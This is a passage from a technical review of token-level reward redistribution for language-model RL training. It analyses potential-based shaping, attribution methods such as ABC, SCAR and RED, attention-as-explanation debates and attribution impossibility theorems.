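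The team also calculated credits in a small grid world where an agent picks up a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. With random behaviour as the baseline, the credit was spread almost evenly over the successful episode. With a baseline that walked towards the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost none. The same action can therefore receive very different credit depending on the baseline behaviour it replaces.

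These tasks are tiny compared with language generation, and Li and colleagues trained no language models. They suggest that replaying episodes helps most when few actions matter and the reward is noisy, and they expect little gain in learning speed when the environment is deterministic, as it is in text generation.

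## Does redistribution leave the training objective unchanged?

Shapley values always add up to the right total, and it is tempting to conclude that training on them must be safe. The argument has four steps:

1. In every response, the token rewards add up to the sequence score.
2. Every policy therefore has the same expected return with the token rewards as with the original score.
3. The policies with the highest expected return are therefore the same.
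4. Training on the token rewards therefore leads towards those policies.

ABC and SCAR satisfy step 1. RED satisfies it up to the prompt's score, which is the same for every response to that prompt. Steps 2 and 3 then follow, as in RUDDER's Theorem 1, but step 4 does not. An update compares the tokens the model might write next, and it rarely credits each of them with the whole sum of the token rewards. If it leaves some of those rewards out, equal totals don't guarantee the same update.

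### Potential-based shaping

A stronger guarantee comes from work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. Careless additions can ruin a policy. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, mention a football-playing robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of extra reward that avoids this:

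$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number, $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is normally 1 for text. Suppose that the potential of a finished response is zero. The extra rewards from a prefix $s$ to the end then telescope to $-\Phi(s)$, so the action values become

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The value of every possible next token falls by the same amount, so each token's advantage and the expected policy gradient stay the same. Return equivalence is a weaker guarantee because it compares only the returns of complete episodes.

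The guarantee requires the potential to be a function of the state, which for text means the prefix. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes state potentials as both necessary and sufficient for preserving the policies of the original process. The potential must also be zero at the end of an episode, a condition Grzes added in 2017. Otherwise the return changes by the potential of the final state, which the policy can influence.

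Researchers have had trouble with the first condition before. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed converting other rewards into potentials that depend on both state and action. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode. Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on many other variables, but they still require the added rewards to be "future-agnostic".

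### Do the published proofs meet the conditions?

Chan and colleagues prove that ABC is safe by defining a potential equal to the sequence score times the total attention weight of the tokens so far. Each new token raises this potential by exactly its own reward, as the theorem requires. But the score and the weights depend on the finished response, so the same prefix can have different potentials. In the earlier example, "A truly moving film." scored 2 and its first three tokens had a combined weight of 0.6, so the prefix "A truly moving" has a potential of 1.2. If the model had instead continued with "waste of time", for a score of −2 and a combined weight of 0.3 on the same three tokens, the prefix would have a potential of −0.6.

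Chan and colleagues' notation avoids this by using the response that the model would write from each prefix. That response is fixed if the model always picks its most probable token. But the potential then rises by the token's reward only if the prefixes before and after the token lead to the same response, which happens only if the model was going to write that token anyway. The theorem also has to cover tokens that the model would not have picked.

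The ABC paper suggests averaging the potential when the model samples its tokens. For a given policy, this average is a function of the prefix. Its rise from one prefix to the next equals the new token's average reward plus the change that the token makes to the average rewards of earlier tokens. ABC doesn't include that change in the new token's reward.

The proof also violates the condition that the final potential be zero, though this does no harm. It adds the attention rewards to the sequence score, so the potential ends at $R$ and the total doubles to $2R$. In practice, ABC mixes the two kinds of reward so that the total stays at $R$. Chan and colleagues warn that their proposition fails when $\beta=1$ and attention alone determines the split, but the total is still $R$, so the best policies are the same in that case too.

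Cao and colleagues also appeal to potential-based shaping for SCAR. In their appendix, they set out to show that SCAR's rewards differ from the original ones by a change in potential, but they show instead that the two sets of rewards have the same total in every episode. That is enough for their theorem as stated, which is about optimal policies, but the argument rests on return equivalence. No potential based on the prefix could produce SCAR's rewards, because they depend on text that comes later. An opening apology, for example, has a Shapley value of 1 if it is the only apology in the letter and 0.5 if the letter ends with another.

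RED passes the test. Li and colleagues use the reward model's score for each prefix as the potential, and that score doesn't depend on later tokens. If we set the potential of a finished response to zero, the extra reward for the last token is the negative of the score for the prefix before it. Adding this to the sequence score gives RED's reward for the last token.

In text, the same construction works for any prefix-based token rewards that preserve the total. The potential of a prefix is the sum of the token rewards so far, and it drops to zero at the end. Prefix-based redistribution is therefore always potential-based shaping, even when it divides the score badly. Token rewards computed from the whole response don't qualify, because the sum for a prefix can depend on later tokens.

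### Three ways to use token rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that even non-optimal redistributions "ensure correct learning", by which they mean that the optimal policies stay the same. Whether training moves towards those policies depends on how the token rewards enter the update.

Credit is right on average if, at every prefix, the difference between the mean credits of any two candidate tokens equals the difference between the mean scores of the responses they lead to. Any term that is the same for all candidates acts as a baseline and cancels.

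With **full-total credit**, each token receives the sum of all the token rewards in its response. That sum equals the sequence score, so the credit passes the test, but how the score is split among the tokens has no effect. GRPO reaches the same result without splitting the score, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for undiscounted rewards that arrive only at the end.

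**Reward-to-go.** Each token receives its own reward and all later ones. If $\tilde r_k$ is the reward of token $k$, token $t$ receives

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\tilde r_k=R-\sum_{k<t}\tilde r_k.$$

The last sum is the reward that the earlier tokens received. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the standard reason for leaving it out, which is that past rewards are fixed once the prefix is fixed, so they are the same for every candidate. This is true of prefix-based rewards. With whole-response rewards, the choice of token $t$ can change what the earlier tokens receive, and the comparison between candidates is wrong by the size of that change. The credit still passes the test if the earlier rewards have the same average for every candidate, but neither ABC nor SCAR ensures this.

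**Own share.** Each token receives only its own reward, or the response's advantage multiplied by the token's own weight. This leaves out later rewards too. The survey on distillation shows that, with prefix-based rewards, the expected error is the contribution of the missing future rewards. It says the result can still be a useful local approximation but shouldn't be described as unbiased. The error disappears if the expected future reward is the same for every candidate. RUDDER's optimal redistribution makes the expected future reward zero, which is why RUDDER can use immediate rewards alone.

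Li and colleagues defend OAR's use of each token's own share by assuming that a response's advantage is a sum of hidden contributions from its tokens. Under uniform credit, each token's update contains its own contribution plus those of all the other tokens, which they treat as noise. This is correct only if the average of the other contributions doesn't depend on which token is chosen. A critical reasoning step may affect the reward only by making the later answer tokens correct. If those tokens hold the contribution, the terms treated as noise contain the step's whole effect.

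### Prefix differences are a baseline

Let $v_k$ be the score of the prefix after $k$ tokens, with $v_T=R$ for the finished response. Under RED, token $k$ earns $v_k-v_{k-1}$, so the reward-to-go from token $t$ is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}(v_k-v_{k-1})=R-v_{t-1}.$$

The score $v_{t-1}$ depends only on the prefix, which the model had already written when it chose token $t$, so it is only a baseline. The expected update would still be correct if the reward model scored prefixes at random. Accurate prefix scores reduce the noise in the update and bad ones increase it, but the split doesn't change which tokens the update favors on average.

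PPO normally changes this through generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that gives less weight to distant prediction errors. Its parameter $\lambda$ is the factor by which the weight shrinks with each token of distance. Let $u_k$ be the prefix score $v_k$ plus the critic's prediction of the rewards still to come. With no discounting, the formula for GAE becomes

$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\lambda^{k-t}u_k-u_{t-1}.$$

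This is ordinary PPO with $u$ as its critic, so RED in effect gives the critic a better starting point. Similarly, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that a form of potential-based shaping is equivalent to a choice of initial parameters.

If $\lambda=1$, the sum disappears and $u_{t-1}$ is a baseline again. If $\lambda=0.95$ and the response has another 100 tokens to go, the true score gets very little weight. Just over half the weight falls on the first 14 estimates, made after token $t$ and after each of the next 13 tokens. These estimates depend on token $t$, so their errors don't cancel.

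Suppose "So" and "Well" are equally good openers for a long answer, but the reward model scores the first 14 prefixes 0.5 too high whenever the answer begins with "So". If the critic hasn't learned to correct this, "So" gets about 0.26 too much credit. With $\lambda=1$, it would get no excess credit. Plain PPO is also biased when $\lambda$ is below 1 and its critic is wrong. RED changes the critic's initial errors, and a perfect critic would remove them.

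A discount factor below 1 causes the same problem, because plain differences no longer telescope, although the theorem's formula, $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, still does. Chan et al. and Cao et al. both set the discount factor to 1, but neither team reports its value of $\lambda$.

### A counterexample with two tokens

Whole-response rewards can go wrong even with $\lambda=1$ and no discounting. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn about attributions that use later steps, but their concern is high variance. The following example is a derivation, not a published result.

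A response has two tokens. The first is *a* or *b* and the second is *c* or *d*, each with probability ½. The score is 1 if the first token is *a*, plus 0.2 if the second is *d*. An attribution method gives the second token 90% of the score if it is *c* and 10% if it is *d*, and gives the rest to the first token.

| Response | Score | Reward of first token | Reward of second token |
|---|---|---|---|
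| *a c* | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| *a d* | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.12 |
| *b c* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b d* | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The rewards in each row add up to the score, so the redistribution is strictly return-equivalent to the original, and *a d* is still the best response. But the second token is last, so its reward-to-go is just its own reward, which averages 0.45 for *c* and 0.07 for *d*. Training therefore favours *c* by 0.38, although *d* raises the score by 0.2.

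The missing credit went to the first token, whose reward averages 0.05 when *c* follows and 0.63 when *d* follows. Choosing *d* therefore raises the first token's reward by 0.58 and does not raise the second token's reward.

After *a*, the gap in favour of *c* is 0.78. The first token's reward-to-go is the full score, so the model correctly learns to start with *a*. It then learns to follow *a* with *c*, and settles on a response that scores 1 when another would score 1.2. This is misplaced credit, meaning that the credit's expected effect on a token's probability differs from the token's true effect on the return. More samples wouldn't help, because the error is in the average itself.

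A better critic wouldn't help either. Its only input is the prefix, so it can at best predict the first token's average reward, which is 0.59 for *a* and 0.09 for *b*. If we replace the first token's actual rewards with these averages, the totals become 1.49 for *a c*, 0.71 for *a d*, 0.09 for *b c* and 0.11 for *b d*. They still average 0.6, like the original scores, but *a c* now has the highest total. Reward-to-go training has the same expected update as if these were the real rewards.

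In their work on counterfactual Shapley values, Li and colleagues define an action's reward as this kind of average, taken over the episodes in which the policy chose that action in that state. They prove that the sum of the credits has the same best policy as the original return. But their version of PPO gives each action its own credit plus a weighted sum of later ones, leaving out earlier ones, so the proof doesn't show that its updates are correct. Their gradient-equivalence lemma doesn't show this either, because it covers only each action's own credit.

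### Does this happen with real attribution rules?

The 90% and 10% shares are artificial, but ordinary rules for dividing a score can have the same effect. In the letter example, a second apology can't raise the score but still gets a Shapley value of 0.5, which comes out of the first apology's share. A closing phrase without an apology gets nothing. The Shapley values divide the score correctly, but training on the reward-to-go would therefore teach the model to apologise twice.

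ABC has the same problem with any token that attracts attention. A review might score 2 whether it ends with a full stop or an exclamation mark. If the full stop gets 30% of the attention and the exclamation mark gets 60%, their rewards are 0.6 and 1.2. Training then favours the exclamation mark even though it doesn't raise the score.

Spreading the score evenly avoids this as long as all responses have the same length. The reward-to-go at each position is then a fixed fraction of the score, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. When lengths vary, the fraction depends on the response's final length. With a score of 1, the 50th token's reward-to-go is 0.51 if the response ends at 100 tokens and about 0.76 if it ends at 200. Training therefore favours tokens that lead to longer responses when scores are positive and to shorter responses when scores are negative.

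This may partly explain why the model trained with RED scored lower when Li and colleagues added the missing prompt score back in equal shares, even though this made the total correct. Equal shares make each token's reward depend on the length of the response, so RED's rewards were no longer prefix-based.

It is hard to say how large these errors are in practice. They depend on how much a typical token changes the shares of earlier tokens. If it changes them little, whole-response rewards behave almost like prefix-based ones.

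### Weights on the advantage

Many methods for mathematical reasoning multiply the response's advantage by a weight for each token. If $b$ is the baseline and $w_t$ is the weight, the mean credit for candidate $a$ at prefix $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_t(R-b)\mid s,a]=\mathbb{E}[w_t\mid s,a]\,\big(Q(s,a)-b\big)+\mathrm{Cov}(w_t,R\mid s,a).$$

A weight that depends only on the prefix before the token, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, is fairly harmless. The covariance is zero and every candidate's advantage is multiplied by the same number, so the update at that prefix has the right direction, although some prefixes count for more than others.

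If the weight depends on the token itself or on later text, both terms can go wrong. Here is the two-token example again, with the second token's shares as weights and the average score of 0.6 as the baseline:

| Response | Score minus baseline | Weight of second token | Credit of second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a c* | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| *a d* | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| *b c* | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.54 |
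| *b d* | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The credit of *d* should exceed that of *c* by 0.2 after either *a* or *b*. After *a*, it is 0.30 lower than that of *c*, so training favours the wrong token. After *b*, it is 0.50 higher, which is the right direction but 2.5 times the correct difference.

The error also depends on the baseline. After *a*, training favours *c* only while the baseline is below 0.975. As the model learns to begin with *a*, the average score rises above 0.975 and training starts to favour *d*. A baseline that follows the average score would therefore eventually correct the mistake in this example, whereas the reward-to-go error is permanent.

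*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published statement of this bias. Its method, HP-RLVR, samples only one response per prompt and uses the average of earlier scores as the baseline. It then compares the model's prediction at each position with a second prediction made with access to the rest of the response and the checker's verdict. Each token gets a weight from 0 to 1, which increases with the difference between the two predictions.

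Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged without weights. They note that the weights depend on the sampled response, so the baseline's contribution may not average to zero when weights are used. They conclude that the method optimises a "weighted surrogate", a stand-in for the original objective.

A biased update can still train a good model. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, HP-RLVR completed the same 100 training steps 1.21 times as fast as GRPO on mathematics, 1.46 times as fast on programming and 2.30 times as fast on ALFWorld, using one response per prompt instead of GRPO's eight. It was more accurate than GRPO on mathematics and less accurate on the other two. The experiments included only one training run per method and no version without the weights, so they don't show how much the bias hurts performance.

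Other methods add constraints that look like safeguards:

- *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* preserves the sign and the mean of the response's advantage.
- *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) introduces CSCR, which gives smaller weights to tokens with higher counterfactual sensitivity. It rescales the weights to keep the total credit fixed, and relies on the response's advantage to determine the direction of the update.
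- *ARCA* (2026) uses weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so that different weighting schemes produce updates of comparable size.

These constraints ensure that no token of a correct response gets a penalty and that no scheme outperforms another just by making larger updates. But the weights in the two-token example are also positive and add up to 1, and they still reverse the preference between *c* and *d*. Each sampled update has the right sign, but the preference depends on the relative sizes of the updates, which the weights distort.

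Rescaling can make a token's weight depend on later text even if the method first computes it from the prefix, because the method then divides it by the sum over the whole response. In a long response, one token usually has little effect on that sum, so this is probably a minor problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues also rescale over the whole trace in RREDCoT, although they start from changes computed from prefixes.

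### Where the methods fall

The table below classifies the main methods by these criteria. For methods that use weights, "total" means the total credit of a response. "Reward-to-go" includes versions that use a critic and give less weight to distant rewards.

Apart from uniform credit, only prefix-based rewards combined with the reward-to-go have a general guarantee of a correct expected update. For these rewards, the guarantee holds exactly only when $\lambda=1$ or the critic is perfect. CompPO is an exception because its gates shrink later credit even when the critic is perfect. P2T, from Wu and colleagues, also changes the total reward.

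| Method | Total preserved? | Based on | How it enters the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | No split | Full total |
| RUDDER | Yes | Prefix | Own share, or reward-to-go with PPO |
| RED with PPO | Except for the prompt's score | Prefix | Reward-to-go |
| CompPO | Yes, score stays at the end | Prefix | Reward-to-go, reduced by gates |
| Even spreading | Yes | Whole response | Reward-to-go |
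| ABC | Yes | Whole response | Reward-to-go |
| SCAR | Yes | Whole response | Reward-to-go |
| Counterfactual Shapley values | Except for the return of the replacement actions | Whole episode | Reward-to-go |
| Grad2Reward | Yes | Whole response | Reward-to-go |
| P2T | No | Whole step | Own share, added to the GRPO advantage |
| Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization | Yes, after rescaling | Whole response | Own share |
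| RREDCoT | Not exactly | Prefixes, rescaled over the whole response | Weight |
| OAR | Yes | Whole response | Weight |
| DATC | Yes | Whole response | Weight |
| CSCR | Yes | Whole response | Weight |
| ARCA | Yes | Rescaled over the whole response | Weight |
| FlowTracer | No | Whole response | Weight |
| Masking whole calculations | No | Whole response | Weight |
| HP-RLVR | No | Whole response | Weight |

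## Do attributions find the tokens that earned the reward?

Some of the methods above have no guarantee of a correct update, but they could still work well if their token rewards were close to the true advantages. That depends on the attribution, which can be correct in several senses:

- It is **faithful** if it describes how the scoring network arrived at its output.
- It is **accurate as credit** if it matches each token's advantage.
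- It is **accurate about quality** if it picks out the tokens that made the response better in the way people wanted the reward model to measure.

Suppose a reward model has learned to add one point to any answer that ends with "I hope this helps!" The phrase doesn't make answers more useful, and the policy already writes it 95% of the time.

| What we want to know | Value for the phrase |
|---|---|
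| How much of the score the reward model gave for it | 1 |
| How much choosing it raises the expected score | 0.05 |
| How much it improves the answer | 0 |

An attribution of 1 is perfectly faithful but 20 times too large as credit. If the policy wrote the phrase only 5% of the time, the advantage would be 0.95, and the same attribution would be nearly right as credit. It would still be wrong about quality, but that error comes from the reward model, and splitting the score differently can't fix it. Most research on attribution tests only for faithfulness.

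### The dispute over attention

ABC uses attention weights as shares of the score, which assumes that a token with twice the weight contributed about twice as much to the score. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, had already tested a weaker claim, that attention ranks words in roughly the right order of importance. They trained small recurrent networks that read a text and then combine its words with a single layer of attention. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking based on gradients and another based on removing each word in turn.

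The table shows the average Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. Ranges cover the classes in a task. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging.

| Task | Attention and gradients | Attention and removal | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
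| Sports newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anaemia records | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A correlation of 0.37 means the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings from gradients and removal agreed more with each other than either did with the ranking from attention.

The difference between the two networks suggests a reason. In a recurrent network, the representation at each word also contains information about its neighbours, so attention to a position isn't the same as attention to the word there. A transformer reward model is more like the recurrent network, because by the final layer, where ABC takes its attention weights, each position contains information from many earlier tokens. Cao and colleagues similarly object that ABC's final-layer weights don't capture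 the computation in earlier layers.

Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, the network attended mostly to "waste". They found other weights that put the attention on "was" and gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights in that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that attention doesn't show which words were responsible for the prediction.

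*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the correlation results but disputes this second argument. A trained network learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide an explanation without being the only possible one. A film review in this dataset has 179 tokens on average, and many ways of combining 179 numbers lead to the same yes-or-no prediction.

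They also point out that some of the tasks barely need attention. When they forced the network to attend equally to every word, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) on the sports newsgroups fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. We learn little about attention in general from shuffling weights that the network doesn't need.

They also tested whether the weights are useful to a different network. They gave fixed weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context, and measured how well it learned the task. The last row uses weights from a network they had trained to make similar predictions with very different attention.

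| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Short review sentences | Diabetes records | Anaemia records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The ordinary weights beat equal weights on all four tasks, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights did much worse on three of the four.

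ABC needs the sizes of the attention weights to be about right, though it doesn't need attention to be the only possible explanation. Both sides accept that the weights often get even the order of the tokens wrong, so ABC can't rely on their sizes. The useful information that Wiegreffe and Pinter found in attention may still be enough to help with film reviews, where ABC's training results were best.

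### Attention since 2019

Later research has mostly moved away from reading importance directly from attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the debate and describes a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith, in which removing high-attention tokens often had little effect while removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused serious failures. The review concludes that raw weights aren't enough to establish causal importance and that researchers need to intervene in the network. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) calls the debate unresolved and points to methods that combine attention with other evidence. One multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, keeping only the positive ones.

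Raw attention weights show how much of a token's vector the network mixes in, but not how long that vector is or whether it points in the same direction as the result. For example, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. *Contribution Weights* (2026) corrects the weights for length and direction. It tested each measure by removing more and more tokens in the order the measure ranked them, and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text. The corrected weights predicted importance better than raw attention for every model, dataset and removal rate tested.

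Attention also collects on tokens that carry little information. A head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and it often goes to the marker at the beginning of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this marker and other special tokens often received such large attributions that they excluded these tokens when rescaling the rest. In their analysis of a small Qwen3 model, the opening marker had more influence in later layers than in early ones. ABC drops the prompt's tokens, which removes a sink at the start of the text but not one inside the response.

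### Why would a full stop earn the reward?

Cao and colleagues illustrated SCAR with the same film review in which ABC gave much of the reward to the final full stop. SCAR gave the full stop only 0.8 points and gave "moving" 4.0.

This is a single example, which the team chose to illustrate the advantages of its own method. But it could plausibly happen even if the attention weights accurately record the final layer. As with FlowTracer's punctuation marks, earlier layers may have gathered information about the whole review at the full stop, where the final layer then reads it. In that case, ABC finds where the information was last stored, but not the words it came from. Following the attention back through the earlier layers might lead to "moving", but ABC uses only one layer.

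As credit, the reward for the full stop is almost certainly wrong, because most alternatives would leave the review just as positive.

### Gradients, removal and sampled values

The ABC example suggests checking attributions against the policy's actual chances of success. Ielanskyi and colleagues did this for gradients and removal. They used the 500 solutions from their cost comparison, each divided into at most 40 segments, with 20 continuations sampled at every boundary. The change in the success rate across a segment served as an estimate of its true advantage. They compared these estimates with three other scores:

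- **Removal** measured how much less probable the rest of the solution became without the segment.
- **Gradients** measured how sensitive the log-probability of the written text was to small changes in the segment's embeddings, ignoring the direction of the effect.
- **RREDCoT** measured how much the segment raised the probability of the reference answer and the reference solution.

The gradient and removal scores correlated strongly with each other. RREDCoT agreed best with the sampled values, especially late in the solution. Ielanskyi and colleagues conclude that attributions made without information about the correct answer will pick up things unrelated to reaching it.

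That conclusion is reasonable, but the study is weaker evidence about reward attribution in general than it might seem, because neither the gradient score nor the removal score used a reward. Both measured what made the rest of the text probable, so a segment that leads firmly to a wrong answer can score as high as one that leads to the right answer. The gradient score, unlike an advantage, also can't be negative. RREDCoT had access to the correct answer and a worked solution, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of extra information. It also doesn't test gradients of a reward model (as in P2T) or removal scores based on one.

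The sampled values are also noisy, which lowers the correlation for every method. If the true chance of success is 50%, the standard error is 0.11 for an average of 20 continuations and 0.16 for the difference between two such averages. Most reasoning steps change the chance of success by much less than that. The typical error was probably smaller, because success is often nearly certain or nearly impossible.

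### Would removal weights be redundant?

Ielanskyi and colleagues also argue that the strong correlation between gradients and removal implies that weighting tokens by removal scores would be redundant, because gradient descent already does much of the same allocation during training. They speculate that the same is true of attention weights.

This doesn't follow. Their gradient score measures how a segment, as an input, affects the probability of the text after it, whereas policy-gradient training changes the probability that the model will write the segment. Suppose a model decides on the second line of a solution to factor an equation, and the next ten lines do the factoring. The second line will have a large gradient score because the next ten depend on it. But under uniform credit, its tokens get the same credit as all the others. The updates for the next ten lines mainly teach the model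 how to continue once it has chosen to factor, and they affect that choice only indirectly, through the shared parameters.

The training results of Khandoga and colleagues also count against the argument. If removal weights were redundant, reversing them should make little difference to training. But normal weights did better than uniform credit, and reversed weights did worse. Averaged over training, the gain from normal weights over uniform credit was statistically significant for both Qwen models but not for the Llama model. However, their method measures the effect on the final answer, so removal scores based only on the following text could still be redundant.

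### Impossibility theorems

Better approximations can't solve every problem with attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the network's output and its output for a baseline input. This property also preserves the total in reward redistribution. A method is linear if, when the output is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and the Shapley values from SHAP have both properties.

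Their main theorem is about using such an attribution to decide how the output would change if one input changed. For example, someone may want to know whether the output would go up or down. Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of detecting each of two possible behaviours correctly, in the worst case over all the networks that behave that way. For any decision rule that uses only the attribution,

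$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin, without using the network at all, already gives a sum of 1. The theorem assumes continuous inputs and a class of networks flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way far from it.

For example, suppose a network has a single input $e$, and its score is 0 at the baseline $e=0$ and 1 at the actual input $e=2$. A complete method must give the input an attribution of 1. But the score could still be rising at $e=2$, or it could have peaked at $e=1.5$ and be falling. The attribution is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a slightly larger $e$ would raise the score.

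Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on real tabular and image data. Integrated gradients and SHAP were little better than guessing at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

The theorem doesn't show that SCAR must fail, because it covers the worst case, and a trained reward model may be much better behaved than the networks in the proof. Tokens are also discrete, although the team expects the same result for inputs with enough distinct values. But the theorem does reveal a real mismatch, because attribution compares "moving" with a null token or a gap, while the policy has to choose between "moving", "touching" and "dull".

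A removal score can be perfectly faithful to a reward model and still not determine a token's credit. Suppose two reward models give the same score to every response the policy can write, but different scores to text with padding tokens in the middle. Both give "A moving film" a score of 2. When a padding token replaces "moving", the first gives 0.5 and the second still gives 2, so the removal score for "moving" is 1.5 under the first and 0 under the second. The policy never writes padding in the middle of a response, so every token has the same advantage under both models. Integrated gradients can also fail to determine credit, because it depends on how the network scores blends of embeddings.

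*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a different limit, with a proof checked by the program Lean. When inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each trained network, stay the same after retraining and rank every input. If two inputs carry the same information, the network from one training run may rely more on the first, and the network from another run more on the second. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

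These were mostly tables of data, and the theorem is about an input's overall importance rather than its role in one response. But words in text are also strongly correlated. Two reward models trained on the same preferences could give high scores to the same answers while their attributions point to different phrases. Averaging the attributions of 25 or more retrained networks makes the ranking stable but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. Retraining large reward models that many times would take a lot of compute.

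### How often does attribution explain a failure?

Tan and colleagues tested attribution on mistakes that language models made on standard benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then used a form of layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much each input token contributed to the model's preference for the wrong token.

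They found a suitable pair of tokens in only a minority of failures:

| Benchmark | Failures with a usable pair |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 20.8% |
| Long tasks for agents | 17.0% |
| Mathematics | 40.7% |
| Programming | 19.6% |

For instructions and agent tasks, the main obstacle was failing to find an alternative token that led to recovery. One may still have existed, and the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters. But the result suggests that many failures aren't caused by one bad token that training could single out.

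Even among the usable cases from the other three benchmarks, attributions to input tokens did not help explain the failure in 23 of the 57 analyzed in detail. Tracing the attributions through the layers explained some of these, but many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. In one, the model chose a wrong digit while calculating a power. In another, most of the preference for the wrong token came from the marker at the beginning of the text, and very little from the reasoning.

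These figures depend on human judgment about what counts as an explanation. On the programming cases, two annotators agreed 47% of the time at first, and 88% after discussing the categories.

The study also compared attribution methods on 60 failures by masking the highest-ranked input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. Relevance propagation needed 1.7 tokens on average and always succeeded. The plain gradient needed 3.7 and succeeded 96.7% of the time. In one example, a model wrote a comma after being told not to use any. The gradient pointed mainly to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean" in the request, while relevance propagation pointed to "not allowed" and "commas".

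Gradient-based token rewards might therefore improve with a more faithful attribution method. Tan and colleagues suggest using relevance propagation to weight tokens in training, but didn't test it. They also studied why a model preferred one token to another, not why a reward model gave a response its score. The results are still discouraging for mathematics, where many credit-assignment methods are used and attribution explained the least.

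### What would a good test look like?

A direct test of an attribution method starts with a prefix and two tokens that the policy might write next. The policy completes the response many times after each token, and the difference between the two average scores is the true difference in credit. The method then assigns credit to the two tokens in those same responses, and its average credits for them should differ by the same amount.

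This is stricter than the correlation in the RREDCoT study, which compares segments at different points in a solution. Training compares tokens that could fill the same position. A method could identify the important positions and still favour the wrong token at each.

If the chance of success is near 50%, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.025 takes about 800 continuations after each token. The continuations also need enough tokens to finish. Ielanskyi and colleagues lost many by cutting them short, including some that would have reached the correct answer. The test should include simple baselines based on a token's position, the length of its segment and the policy's uncertainty, since these can account for part of an attribution method's success.

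A less demanding test is to plant the cause. To check whether an attribution is faithful, researchers can build a reward model that gives a known bonus for a particular phrase and see whether the attribution assigns that bonus to the phrase. To check credit, they need to plant a decision. Suppose a policy opens with "Factor" or "Expand" equally often, and succeeds 90% of the time after "Factor" and 10% after "Expand". The correct credits are +0.4 for "Factor" and −0.4 for "Expand", even if the checker looks only at the final answer. Repeating an intermediate result near the end would also test for explaining away. The key-and-chest environment used to test Align-RUDDER applies the same principle to game actions.

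Sampling takes a lot of compute, but testing attributions requires far less of it than training does. Ielanskyi and colleagues used about 100 GPU-hours to estimate values at up to 40 points in solutions to 30 competition problems. That is too slow to repeat for every training batch, but practical as a one-time check of a method that uses less compute.

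## What does training do with wrong attributions?

An attribution method can be wrong about most individual tokens and still train a good model if its errors cancel out over many responses. The errors won't cancel if the method consistently gives the same kinds of tokens too much or too little credit.

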